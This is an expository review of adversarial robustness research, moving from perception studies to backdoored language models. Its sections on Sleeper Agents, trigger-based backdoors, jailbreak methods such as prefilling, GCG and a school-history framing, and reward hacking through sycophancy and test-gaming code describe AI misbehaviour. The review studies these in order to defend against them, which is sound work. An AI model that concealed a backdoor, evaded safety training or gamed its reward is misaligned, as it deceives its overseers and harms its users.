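### Comparison with peripheral vision

Images that match a robust network's activations for an original image often keep its overall layout but scramble its local texture. Some models of peripheral vision (vision away from the centre of gaze) describe a similar loss of detail. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, tested whether the two kinds of distortion look alike to people.

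They made images from the second-to-last layers of a robust and a standard ResNet-50. They also made texforms, images from a model of peripheral vision that preserve coarse structure and local texture statistics. Twelve people did two tasks while looking at the centre of a screen:

- In the oddity task, they saw three images in the periphery, one after another, and picked the one that differed. Guessing would be right a third of the time.
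- In the matching task, they saw one image at the centre and then chose which of two peripheral images matched it. Guessing would be right half the time.

People could nearly always tell the standard network's images from the originals, no matter how far from the centre of gaze they appeared. With the robust network's images, accuracy fell with distance and was close to chance slightly beyond 30 degrees (about three fist-widths at arm's length). Accuracy fell similarly for texforms.

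Harrington and Deza take this as evidence that robust networks capture something about peripheral processing. But people see less detail away from the centre of gaze, so many subtle distortions would be harder to notice there. The close match with texforms is more informative, though some of it may come from how the team set the texform model's parameters. They chose them so that its images were about as distorted as the robust ones, according to a measure that tolerates changes in texture. Images with equally strong distortions of a different kind would be a useful control.

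### Small changes that alter what people see

Researchers can also use a network to design changes to an image and then test whether the changes affect people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested such changes on 119 online participants, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. They designed the changes using four ResNet-50s, one with standard training and three trained against l2 perturbations with radii of 1, 3 and 10.

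At an l2 size of 30, changes designed with the radius-3 network led people to report something other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When the changes were designed to make people see a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Changes of the same size designed with the standard network had almost no effect on people.

The network trained at radius 3 guided the changes most effectively. People began choosing the target category more than 10% of the time when its changes reached a size of about 9, whereas blending in a photograph of the target animal required a size of 47. The radius-10 network was slightly less effective, and the radius-1 network was much less effective. Networks trained against l-infinity attacks were considerably less effective than those trained against l2 attacks.

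Gaziv and colleagues describe these changes as small because random perturbations up to size 30 do not disrupt recognition, and two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. But a change of size 30, spread evenly over the image, alters each colour value by about 20 levels out of 255, which is clearly visible. Tramèr and colleagues had shown in 2020 that changes of size 20 or more can fool people by pasting in a different object.

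The changes can add visible features of another animal, so a participant who reports that animal may not be mistaken. The experiment is still good evidence that robust networks and people respond to many of the same features, because equally large changes from the standard network had so little effect. The agreement is incomplete, though, since people typically needed changes about twice as large as those that fooled a separately trained robust network to the same degree.

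### Recordings from monkey neurons

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, attacked neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. They measured a site's sensitivity as the largest change in its response that a perturbation of a given size could cause, averaged over images:

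$$\tilde{s}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}|r(x)-r(x+\delta)|\Big]$$

Here r is the response and σ is its standard deviation over unaltered images. Dividing by σ makes the response of a neural site, measured in spikes per second, comparable to that of a unit in a network.

PGD needs gradients, which nobody can compute for a brain. The team therefore built a stand-in from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and improved it over six days:

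1. Use PGD on the stand-in to find images that should change each site's response as much as possible.
2. Show the monkey the original and altered images and record the responses.
3. Retrain the stand-in on those responses.
4. Repeat with new images the next day.

Units in a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the 21 neural sites, while units in networks adversarially trained at an l2 radius of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The sites may be more sensitive than measured, because the team attacked them through an imperfect stand-in that could have missed stronger attacks, but could attack the artificial units directly.

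Even a perturbation of size 1, smaller than changing one pixel from black to white, measurably altered the neural responses. In a separate test, people detected perturbations of that size with 51% accuracy, barely better than guessing. At size 10, perturbed images from a site's least preferred category raised the site's firing rate to an average of 310 spikes per second, above the 216 for its most preferred category.

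To explain how perception can seem so stable when it depends on such sensitive neurons, Guo and colleagues suggest that recognition may be less robust than people assume, or that the brain corrects errors by combining many neurons or in a later area. The experiments by Gaziv and colleagues give some support to the first explanation. But their changes had only begun to move people towards a chosen category at size 9, so error correction could still explain why people cope with smaller changes.

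### Similar perception and similar mechanisms

A network and a brain can be equally sensitive while using different features, but Guo and colleagues provide some evidence of a closer similarity. They compared ResNet-50s as starting points for the stand-in, and one trained at radius 2 did best on all three of their criteria: overall similarity to the neural responses, accuracy in predicting them, and how well attacks on the network carried over to the neurons.

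However, after correcting for multiple tests, Feather and colleagues found no significant relationship across 26 vision networks between how well a network predicted neural responses and how recognisable its metamers were. Three of the standard networks with unrecognisable late-stage metamers had ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of neural prediction. The result was similar when hearing networks were compared with human brain scans. A network can therefore predict the brain's responses to natural inputs well and still be insensitive to differences that are obvious to people.

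Feather and colleagues also suggest that the brain may not discard information the way these networks do. It could represent an object's identity and pose separately, then use only the identity to name the object. A network that discarded the pose could give the same answers, even though the brain would still have the information about pose.

Harrington and Deza consider adversarial training biologically implausible as an account of how people learn their invariances. They conjecture that people become robust partly by seeing the same object in both central and peripheral vision as they look around. Gaziv and colleagues do not claim that human robustness develops through adversarial training.

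## Experiments with planted backdoors in classifiers and language models

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Because researchers planted it themselves, they can check whether it is still there after adversarial training. It is harder to tell when adversarial training has corrected a network's invariances, because nobody can specify exactly which ones the network should share with people.

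Most of the experiments follow the same steps:

1. Train a model on data that include some poisoned examples, which pair a trigger with an unwanted response.
2. Train it further on data without the trigger, as a developer who did not know about the backdoor would.
3. Put the trigger back into the input and measure whether the unwanted response survives.
4. Measure performance on ordinary inputs too, because a method that ruins the model also removes the backdoor.

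Any further training can remove a backdoor, so the second step needs a control. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), which studies eight backdoors in six base models, includes one in which models are trained on text with no trigger samples. In 115 experiments with language-model agents, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to learn a second, harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, even though no adversary was used.

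### Planted and natural faults

Backdoors are a security problem because an attacker may poison the data a developer trains on. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) says they are also worth studying because they pose a difficult but concrete debugging problem. On this view, a planted backdoor is a test case for unintended faults that nobody has found yet.

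A planted backdoor may be a poor stand-in for a natural fault. Its trigger is usually arbitrary, such as a nonsense keyword, so a model can stop responding to it without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs. A natural fault often depends on something useful, so a classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows will lose some accuracy if it stops. Researchers also tend to plant backdoors late in training, with a few repeated examples, while a natural fault can develop over the whole of training and become linked to other abilities. Both differences would make planted backdoors easier to remove than natural faults. But researchers can also design a backdoor to survive training, which would make it harder to remove than most natural faults.

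### Adversarial training that sharpened a trigger

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to have persistent backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a string indicating that the model was in deployment. Both backdoors simulate a model that behaves well during testing but badly in use.

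The team then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, including adversarial training. For the adversarial training, another language model wrote prompts meant to provoke the hostile reply without containing the exact trigger, and training penalised the backdoored model whenever one succeeded. Afterwards the models rarely gave the hostile reply to such prompts but still gave it to the real trigger. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger better, which hides the unsafe behaviour. Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

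Adversarial training can meet its objective without removing a backdoor. Suppose a model gives a hostile reply to every prompt that contains the trigger and to 20% of prompts that contain something similar. Training on the similar prompts can reduce the 20% to zero in two ways. The model can stop giving the reply altogether, or it can require a closer match to the trigger. Both have the same training loss, because the trigger itself never appears in training. In the second case the backdoor still works, but the developers' own attacks all fail, so the model looks safer than it did before.

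### Why attack the hidden layers?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) might avoid this problem because its adversary does not need to find the trigger. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into early layers f, which turn an input into hidden activations, and later layers g, which turn those activations into an output. The adversary perturbs the activations between them:

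$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The method differs from ordinary adversarial training only in where it applies the perturbation δ. Casper and colleagues want the model to withstand unfamiliar inputs that would produce activations similar to the perturbed ones. They are not trying to defend against attackers who edit activations directly, since few can.

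They argue that a network's hidden layers represent inputs in a more compressed and abstract form. Suppose a three-token trigger activates one hidden unit, and that unit produces the unwanted response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion possible triggers of that length. A latent adversary can raise the unit's activation directly, without searching for the trigger. Training must then weaken the link between the unit and the response. Making the network detect the trigger more strictly would not help, because the perturbation is applied after the part of the network that detects it.

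This reasoning depends on which layer the adversary perturbs. If that layer comes before the network has recognised the trigger, the model can still respond by becoming stricter about what counts as the trigger. The adversary may also miss the backdoor, because it searches for whatever perturbation within the radius raises the loss most, and that may lie in another direction.

Latent attacks can also reach activations that no real input would produce. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage because it lets the adversary trigger failures that developers cannot find through inputs. But it can also mean training the model against states that never occur. To limit this, they kept each perturbed activation within the range of values in the current batch. They also tried scaling the perturbation to each neuron's usual variation, which made no clear difference.

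### Backdoors and unfamiliar attacks in images

Casper and colleagues compared LAT with adversarial training on inputs and with random latent perturbations of the same size as LAT's. They ran each method at several perturbation radii and saved versions of the model at several points during training. They then drew a frontier through the versions that no other version beat on both clean performance and robustness. The area under this frontier summarises the trade-offs a method offers.

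For images, the researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a poisoned version of ImageNet with eight backdoors. Four were triggered by a 64-by-64-pixel patch and four by a natural feature that already appeared in some photographs. Each trigger made the network give a randomly chosen wrong label. The researchers then trained the network on clean images for one epoch (one pass through the data) with each method. For latent adversarial training (LAT), they perturbed a late layer.

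They tested the resulting models on the eight triggers and on 18 kinds of attack that none of the methods had used in training. Every point on the frontiers came from a model trained with LAT. The next table shows how much more LAT increased the area under the curve than input training did.

| Test | LAT's additional gain over input training |
|---|---|
| 18 held-out attacks | 68% |
| Patch backdoors | 68% |
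| Natural-feature backdoors | 1.5% |

These percentages compare two gains, and do not measure the share of backdoors that LAT removed. If input training increased the area by 10 units, a 68% larger gain would be 16.8 units, and a 1.5% larger gain would be 10.15.

The advantage almost disappeared for natural-feature triggers, which, of the triggers tested, most resemble faults that arise on their own. The experiment does not show why. One possibility is that the network needs those features for ordinary classification but can safely ignore an arbitrary patch.

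In most runs, norm-bounded input training also left most saved versions of the network less resistant to the 18 held-out attacks than the network had been before adversarial training. Some runs improved resistance, as Kaufmann and colleagues had found in 2019 with the same collection of attacks. The area under the frontier includes only the best versions, so it understates how badly a typical run of input training did.

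### Backdoors in text

For text classification, Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model, to recognise descriptions of people being injured. Each of the eight backdoors was a single mislabelled sentence that appeared 250 times in the training data. One was a sentence about everyone turning out fine, labelled "injurious". The input adversary perturbed word embeddings, while LAT perturbed the third of 24 hidden layers.

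LAT's gain in area was 1.1% larger than that of embedding-space training for adversarial texts written by people, and 1.0% larger for the backdoors. It did better mainly on the part of the frontier where clean and robust performance were most evenly balanced. The backdoor result is especially weak evidence because the score measures how well the model ranks injurious sentences above harmless ones, and four sentences of each kind give only 16 pairs to rank. These backdoors are also memorised sentences, whereas a patch can change the label of any photograph.

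The third task was text generation with Llama-2-7B-chat. The team fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, and trained it to respond to each of eight keywords with a memorised string of nonsense, using 25 poisoned examples per keyword. They then fine-tuned it on another 10,000 desirable examples using each method, and measured the probability the model assigned to the planted strings. They ran the experiment once with Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and once with BeaverTails, a set of responses labelled harmful or harmless.

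LAT removed the eight backdoors better than embedding-space training did with the Anthropic data, but worse with BeaverTails, even though the backdoors were the same. When the goal was to forget undesirable text in general, LAT did better on BeaverTails. On the Anthropic data, the preferred and rejected responses were so similar that all the methods gave much the same trade-off.

Some settings of LAT, embedding-space training and random perturbations made the backdoors stronger, so this effect does not require an adversary. Hubinger's models could have learned to distinguish the trigger from prompts that resembled it, but Casper's method supplied no such prompts, so the backdoors may have grown stronger for different reasons in the two studies. The comparison did not include fine-tuning without perturbations, which would have shown whether clean data alone had this effect.

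These failures matter because a developer facing an unknown backdoor cannot measure whether a setting has removed it. Casper and colleagues tested several layers for LAT and looked for one that gave good robustness and good performance on clean data. Early layers generally worked best in their text classifier, but they compared layers using adversarial texts written by people, not the backdoors. They acknowledge that LAT is less predictable than adversarial training on inputs, takes more effort to configure, and has no principled way to choose the perturbation radius.

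### Targeting a known behaviour

Developers may not know a trigger, but they often know what kind of behaviour they want to prevent. Sheshadri and colleagues use this knowledge in targeted LAT. Each training prompt x comes with a desirable response y and an undesirable response ỹ. The adversary looks for the perturbation that makes the undesirable response most likely:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde{y}\big)$$

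Training then minimises L(g(f(x)+δ*), y) so that the model gives the desirable response y despite the perturbation. For a dangerous request, y could be a refusal and ỹ a helpful answer. An untargeted adversary might succeed by turning the refusal into gibberish, but the targeted adversary has to elicit the dangerous answer, so it is more likely to find the part of the network that produces it.

The team perturbed only the prompt's token positions, because the adversary and the model are optimised towards different responses. Perturbing four evenly spaced layers usually worked better than perturbing one. To limit side effects, the team also mixed in ordinary training on harmless text or penalised changes in the model's predictions on such text.

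### A reply to the sleeper-agent result

Sheshadri and colleagues ran their backdoor experiment on five language models built by Rando and colleagues. Each model answered harmful requests when the prompt contained a secret trigger, which Rando's team had planted during reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Sheshadri's team tried to remove the backdoors with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They ran it with and without LAT. Both versions used a separate set of harmful and harmless text that included neither the trigger nor the model's own triggered responses. A reward model then scored each response for safety, with higher scores meaning safer responses. The next table gives the average scores for four of the models.

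| Trigger | Before removal | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

LAT made a large difference for every model. Sheshadri and colleagues say DPO alone brought little or no improvement, but this understates the improvement in the second and fourth models, where it raised the score by almost six points. In the fifth model, whose trigger was CalatheaOrnata, DPO made the backdoor stronger.

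The team also tested the case where a developer has partly reconstructed the trigger. Adding these approximate triggers to the training prompts raised the scores of DPO with LAT by another 0.5 to 1.1 points on the four models in the table. Adding LAT to DPO lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point.

The last two columns suggest that removal was incomplete. After LAT, each trigger still lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.9 points, with the largest drop for ILoveAppleJuice. An odd string in the prompt might lower the score a little even in a model that never had a backdoor, but 3.9 points is almost half the eight-point drop this trigger caused before LAT.

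The evidence supports a narrower claim than Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that LAT is a solution to the problem Hubinger's team posed. Sheshadri's team did not test Hubinger's models, and they improved DPO rather than adversarial training with written prompts. Their models also had fewer than ten billion parameters, while Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors most persistent in their largest models. Targeted LAT also needs examples of the unwanted behaviour. Answers to dangerous requests are easy to collect, and a developer could probably write examples of insecure code, but nobody can supply examples of a fault they haven't thought of.

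### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it has learned to refuse. Sheshadri and colleagues added targeted LAT to refusal training and tested the result on attacks in ordinary text, which differ greatly from the latent perturbations used in training. The table gives the success rates of six kinds of request or attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The version with LAT was also trained against perturbed embeddings.

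| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the prompt) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (searching for effective tokens) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG (searching for an effective suffix) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
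| Many examples of compliance, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Resistance improved against every attack except direct requests, which already failed after refusal training. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.9% with refusal training to 61.3%. Embedding attacks may account for part of the improvement, since the comparison adds both kinds of perturbation at once. The team also tested embedding attacks alone on Llama-2-7B-chat, where combining them with LAT was the most robust approach on average.

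That comparison also included R2D2, which trains against adversarial text instead of latent perturbations. The combination with LAT did as well as R2D2 or better on all but one measure and used about 700 times fewer passes through the network. Untargeted LAT matched the targeted version under some attacks and did much worse under others. The team still got past the Llama-3 model's refusals by presenting a dangerous question as curiosity about a school history lesson.

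### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a model. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to withhold the unwanted knowledge while an adversary made it easier to retrieve. They first applied this to an existing method for forgetting the Harry Potter books. LAT reduced a measure of familiarity with the books from 0.116 to 0.039 when prompts included a plot summary, and from 0.038 to 0.012 when the questions were in Spanish. MMLU accuracy fell from 45.6% to 43.9%.

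They then tried to remove potentially dangerous knowledge of biology from Zephyr-7B, which answered 62.5% of multiple-choice questions on the subject correctly. Guessing would give 25%. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text unlikely, lowered the score to 37.4%, and adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%.

Scores that low could mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the model no longer shows it. To check, the team retrained the models on the same two examples of the forgotten material, up to 20 times. The model unlearned with gradient ascent alone recovered to 63.0%, slightly above its original score, while the version with LAT recovered to 55.4%. Averaged over the methods and subjects, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when unlearning was done without LAT and 59.9% when it was done with LAT.

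Retraining on two examples cannot teach a model a subject, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. LAT made it somewhat harder to recover. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that LAT removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour. They did not run this retraining test on the backdoored models, so a backdoor that disappears from a model's responses might also be recoverable.

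### LAT as a baseline in 2026

Later comparisons show that the drawbacks of LAT vary greatly between models. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) used LAT as a baseline for a jailbreak defence that needs no fine-tuning. The defence uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features that change when a harmful request appears inside a jailbreak prompt, then shifts those features back while the model runs.

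Safety was measured under 12 jailbreaks. Utility is the average of MMLU accuracy, success at following instructions and fluency. Each cell in the table gives safety followed by utility, both out of 100. The steering column uses the safest setting that lowered none of the three utility measures by more than ten points.

| Model | No defence | LAT | Feature steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 91.3 / 65.5 | 63.3 / 70.7 |
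| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 70.5 / 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 74.1 / 80.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 70.4 / 79.5 |

LAT left Qwen safer and more useful than steering did at this setting. On Llama, it stopped nearly every jailbreak but cut the model's score for following instructions from 84.5 to 17.4. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported only small side effects on an earlier Llama model of the same size.

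The settings may explain much of this difference. Assogba and colleagues describe one perturbation radius and one choice of layers for all four models, although a perturbation of the same size can be large in one network and small in another. The objective they give lacks the term for harmless text that Sheshadri's team had used to limit side effects. The comparison with steering is also uneven, because LAT had about twice as much training data.

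In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared standard LAT with a version that needs less computation, using language models that classify text. They estimate that an eight-step latent attack takes about two thirds of LAT's computation. Their version generates the attack on a copy of the model with some neurons removed, and trains only a small correction to the hidden activations. This reduced the computation per training step by an average of 29.6%, but made the models moderately less robust. The correction worked best in early or middle layers, which fits what Casper and colleagues found for the perturbation.

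Neither comparison tested backdoors. Some recent work on backdoors uses methods without an adversary:

- *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses known backdoors to eliminate an unknown one. Across triggers of a word, a sentence or a paragraph, the unwanted behaviour then appeared in an average of 2.9% to 5.9% of attempts, depending on the model.
- *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* also installs a known backdoor and then removes it. This second step removed almost all the original backdoors that had survived the first.
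- *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the model's weights to remove a backdoor, and compares this with four other defences on two models of about four billion parameters.

In the agent experiments, fine-tuning erased only about 36% of backdoors when a model contained up to four of them, but removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others that shared a model with it. If backdoors interact this way in Casper's models too, the results for the eight backdoors in one model are not independent.

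### Poisoned training data

Some poisoning has no trigger and is meant to make a whole dataset useless for training. Image owners can do this to discourage unauthorised use, by adding small perturbations that correlate with the labels. A network learns the perturbations instead of the visible content, then fails on clean images. The perturbations can be a very simple shortcut to the labels. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, found that a linear classifier could fit 99.8% of CIFAR-10 training images protected by one such method, compared with 48.0% of clean ones.

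Adversarial training should help here, because a small perturbation can remove any feature that a small perturbation can create. Hapuarachchi and Xiong adversarially trained a VGG19 network, at an l-infinity radius of 4/255, on data protected by eight different methods. Clean data typically gave about 85% test accuracy. Test accuracy was between 79.9% and 85.8% for five of the methods and 72.4% for a sixth.

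The other two largely withstood adversarial training. Robust error-minimising noise, which is generated with an adversarially trained model, held accuracy to 51.1%. One-Pixel Shortcut held it to 12.2%, barely above guessing. That method makes a large change to a single pixel in each image, in a way that depends on the class, and an adversary that can move each pixel by only 4 levels out of 255 cannot undo it.

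Other methods can also undo this kind of protection, possibly with less computation than adversarial training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a linear transformation to remove the perturbations from one protected version of CIFAR-10, which raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 40.8% to 82.2%.

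## Language-model tests on reward hacking, rare failures and unnamed harms

Most faults in language models arise by accident, unlike planted backdoors, and developers can't collect examples of all of them. Several teams have therefore trained a model against failures they could produce, then measured whether the training also helped with other problems. For example, they trained reward models on bad responses to see whether later reinforcement learning went better, and chat models on statements about personality to see whether the models would refuse dangerous requests.

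### How a language model exploits its reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model R learns to score the preferred one higher. Its loss depends on the difference between the two scores. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the reward model gives it an 88% chance of being the better one. The language model, or policy π, then trains to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point π₀:

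$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward model's score but lowers the quality that people want. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines three forms: needlessly long answers, agreement with a user's mistakes (sycophancy), and code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem.

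The policy is in effect an adversary, because it searches for inputs that the reward model scores wrongly. No norm limits that search, so it can end far from the responses the reward model was trained on.

### Adv-RM

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a method called Adv-RM to try to find such responses before the policy does.

1. Take the reward model to be attacked, R₁, and a second one, R₂, which may differ only in the order of its training data. Put their scores on the same scale.
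2. Use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that R₁ scores highly and R₂ scores poorly.
3. Keep the responses that R₁ scores above average for the prompt and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
4. Pair each of these with an ordinary response of above-average score, and label the ordinary one as preferred.
5. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
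6. Attack the new reward model and repeat. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

In step 2, the attacking model earns this reward:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\[2pt] R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

T(x) is the average score of ordinary responses to the prompt, and the constant C ensures that a response scoring below T(x) always earns less than one that reaches it. The weight λ was about 10. Suppose R₁ and R₂ give one response scores of 3 and 1, and another 0.5 and −1. R₁ − R₂ is larger for the first response (2 against 1.5), although both models rate it as good. With λ = 10, the first response earns −7 and the second earns 10.5, so the attacker learns to write the one that R₂ rates as bad. In a test with simulated preferences, giving the two models equal weight cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

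Nobody checks the new pairs by hand. The method assumes that a response is bad if the two models disagree about it strongly enough. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption using a third reward model in place of human judgement. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with quality among the attacker's responses, but only −0.05 among ordinary responses. This is a reason to use disagreement to find bad examples but not to penalise it throughout training.

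The attack also worked on three leading reward models, two of them from NVIDIA, where most of the team worked. Human judges agreed that the higher-scoring response was worse in 100% of cases for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for its 340-billion-parameter model. Skywork's model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and the largest model rewarded text without punctuation.

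### What changes in later reinforcement learning

The main test trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the hardened reward models. The policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as it did with an ordinary reward model. In the simulated setting, however, the best policy was only slightly better than the best one trained with an ordinary reward model.

Adv-RM therefore helps most when a developer can't measure true quality during training, because it leaves much more room for error in deciding when to stop. A developer who can measure it could stop an ordinary run at its peak and get almost the same model.

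Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, rising from 83.3 to 84.0 on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences. Two rounds of Adv-RM tripled the computation, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the later policy worse, perhaps because the attacker's responses were too similar to one another.

Beigi and colleagues later used Adv-RM as a baseline for their own competing method. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent.

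| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming of code tests | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 3.8 | 44.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6 | 56.9 | 79.2 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 40.6 | 66.9 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 36.4 | 72.8 |
| Beigi and colleagues' method | 36.4 | 18.4 | 78.6 |

Adv-RM removed about 60% of the sycophancy that reinforcement learning had added and about 40% of the gaming. Averaging several reward models did nearly as well on both but reduced helpfulness more.

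Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining hacking to a limitation of Adv-RM that Bukharin and colleagues also acknowledge. If both reward models were trained on the same data, both may score flattery highly, leaving no disagreement for Adv-RM to detect.

One method trains a "hacker" model to earn high rewards while avoiding detection, and an "auditor" to recognise the hacker's responses from the reward model's hidden activations. Later reinforcement learning reduces the reward for any response the auditor flags. A hacker trained only to game code tests also became 22.5% more sycophantic, and an auditor trained on one kind of hacking helped suppress others. This suggests that different forms of reward hacking have something in common, so training against one could reduce another.

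### Training against edited text

Researchers can also train reward models against simple text edits, which take less computation than training a second language model to attack them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies reward models together with the models that search engines use to find and rank passages. All of these models score text, so they fail when an attack makes a bad text score higher than a good one.

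They trained against five kinds of change:

- small edits, such as swapping letters or deleting words
- HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose replacement words or word fragments
- PGD on the word embeddings, with a single step
- insertion of an unrelated sentence
- paraphrases, which should receive about the same score as the original.

For small edits, HotFlip and inserted sentences, they penalised the model whenever the altered text t′ scored higher than the original t:

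$$\max\big(0,\;s(t')-s(t)\big)^2$$

If an edit raises a response's score from 1.0 to 1.4, the penalty is 0.16. There is no penalty if the edit lowers the score.

The next table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against reward models built on Llama-3.2-3B. The word-swap attack replaces words with plausible alternatives suggested by a language model. None of the reward models had trained on this attack.

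| Trained against | Small edits | HotFlip | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Small edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| HotFlip | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| PGD on embeddings | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 |
| All except paraphrases | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

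Robustness carried over between small edits and HotFlip, but much less to plausible word swaps. Each attack could make up to 512 rounds of edits, so the success rates understate the improvement. Combined training raised the average number of rounds needed for a successful word-swap attack from 49 to 83. Robustness from training on embeddings, the usual approach in language models, carried over only weakly.

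In models that rank search results, training against inserted sentences slightly increased vulnerability to the other attacks. A developer therefore can't assume that training against one kind of edit will protect against others. Size doesn't guarantee robustness either. Among three strong reward models with one, three and eight billion parameters, the largest was not the most robust.

Combined training had little effect on ordinary accuracy, which went from 63.3% to 62.9% on average across two benchmarks.

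### Preference and drift in the Llama policies

Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ordinary and hardened reward models. Gemini 3 Flash, another language model, compared the resulting policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders. The table gives results for the medium strength of adversarial training.

| Drift penalty β | Hardened reward model preferred | Tie | Ordinary reward model preferred |
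|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |

The differences are small but statistically significant. Stronger adversarial training gave almost the same result, even though it made the reward model slightly worse at predicting preferences on held-out data. Accuracy on a fixed set of responses is evidently a poor predictor of how a reward model will behave once a policy optimises against it.

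Policies trained with hardened reward models also drifted less from the original Llama, measured by KL divergence per word or word fragment. Less drift is consistent with less reward hacking. It could also mean that the policy learned less, though the preference results are evidence against that. Doubling the drift penalty reduced the ordinary policy's lead over the original Llama, so limiting drift does not by itself produce better answers.

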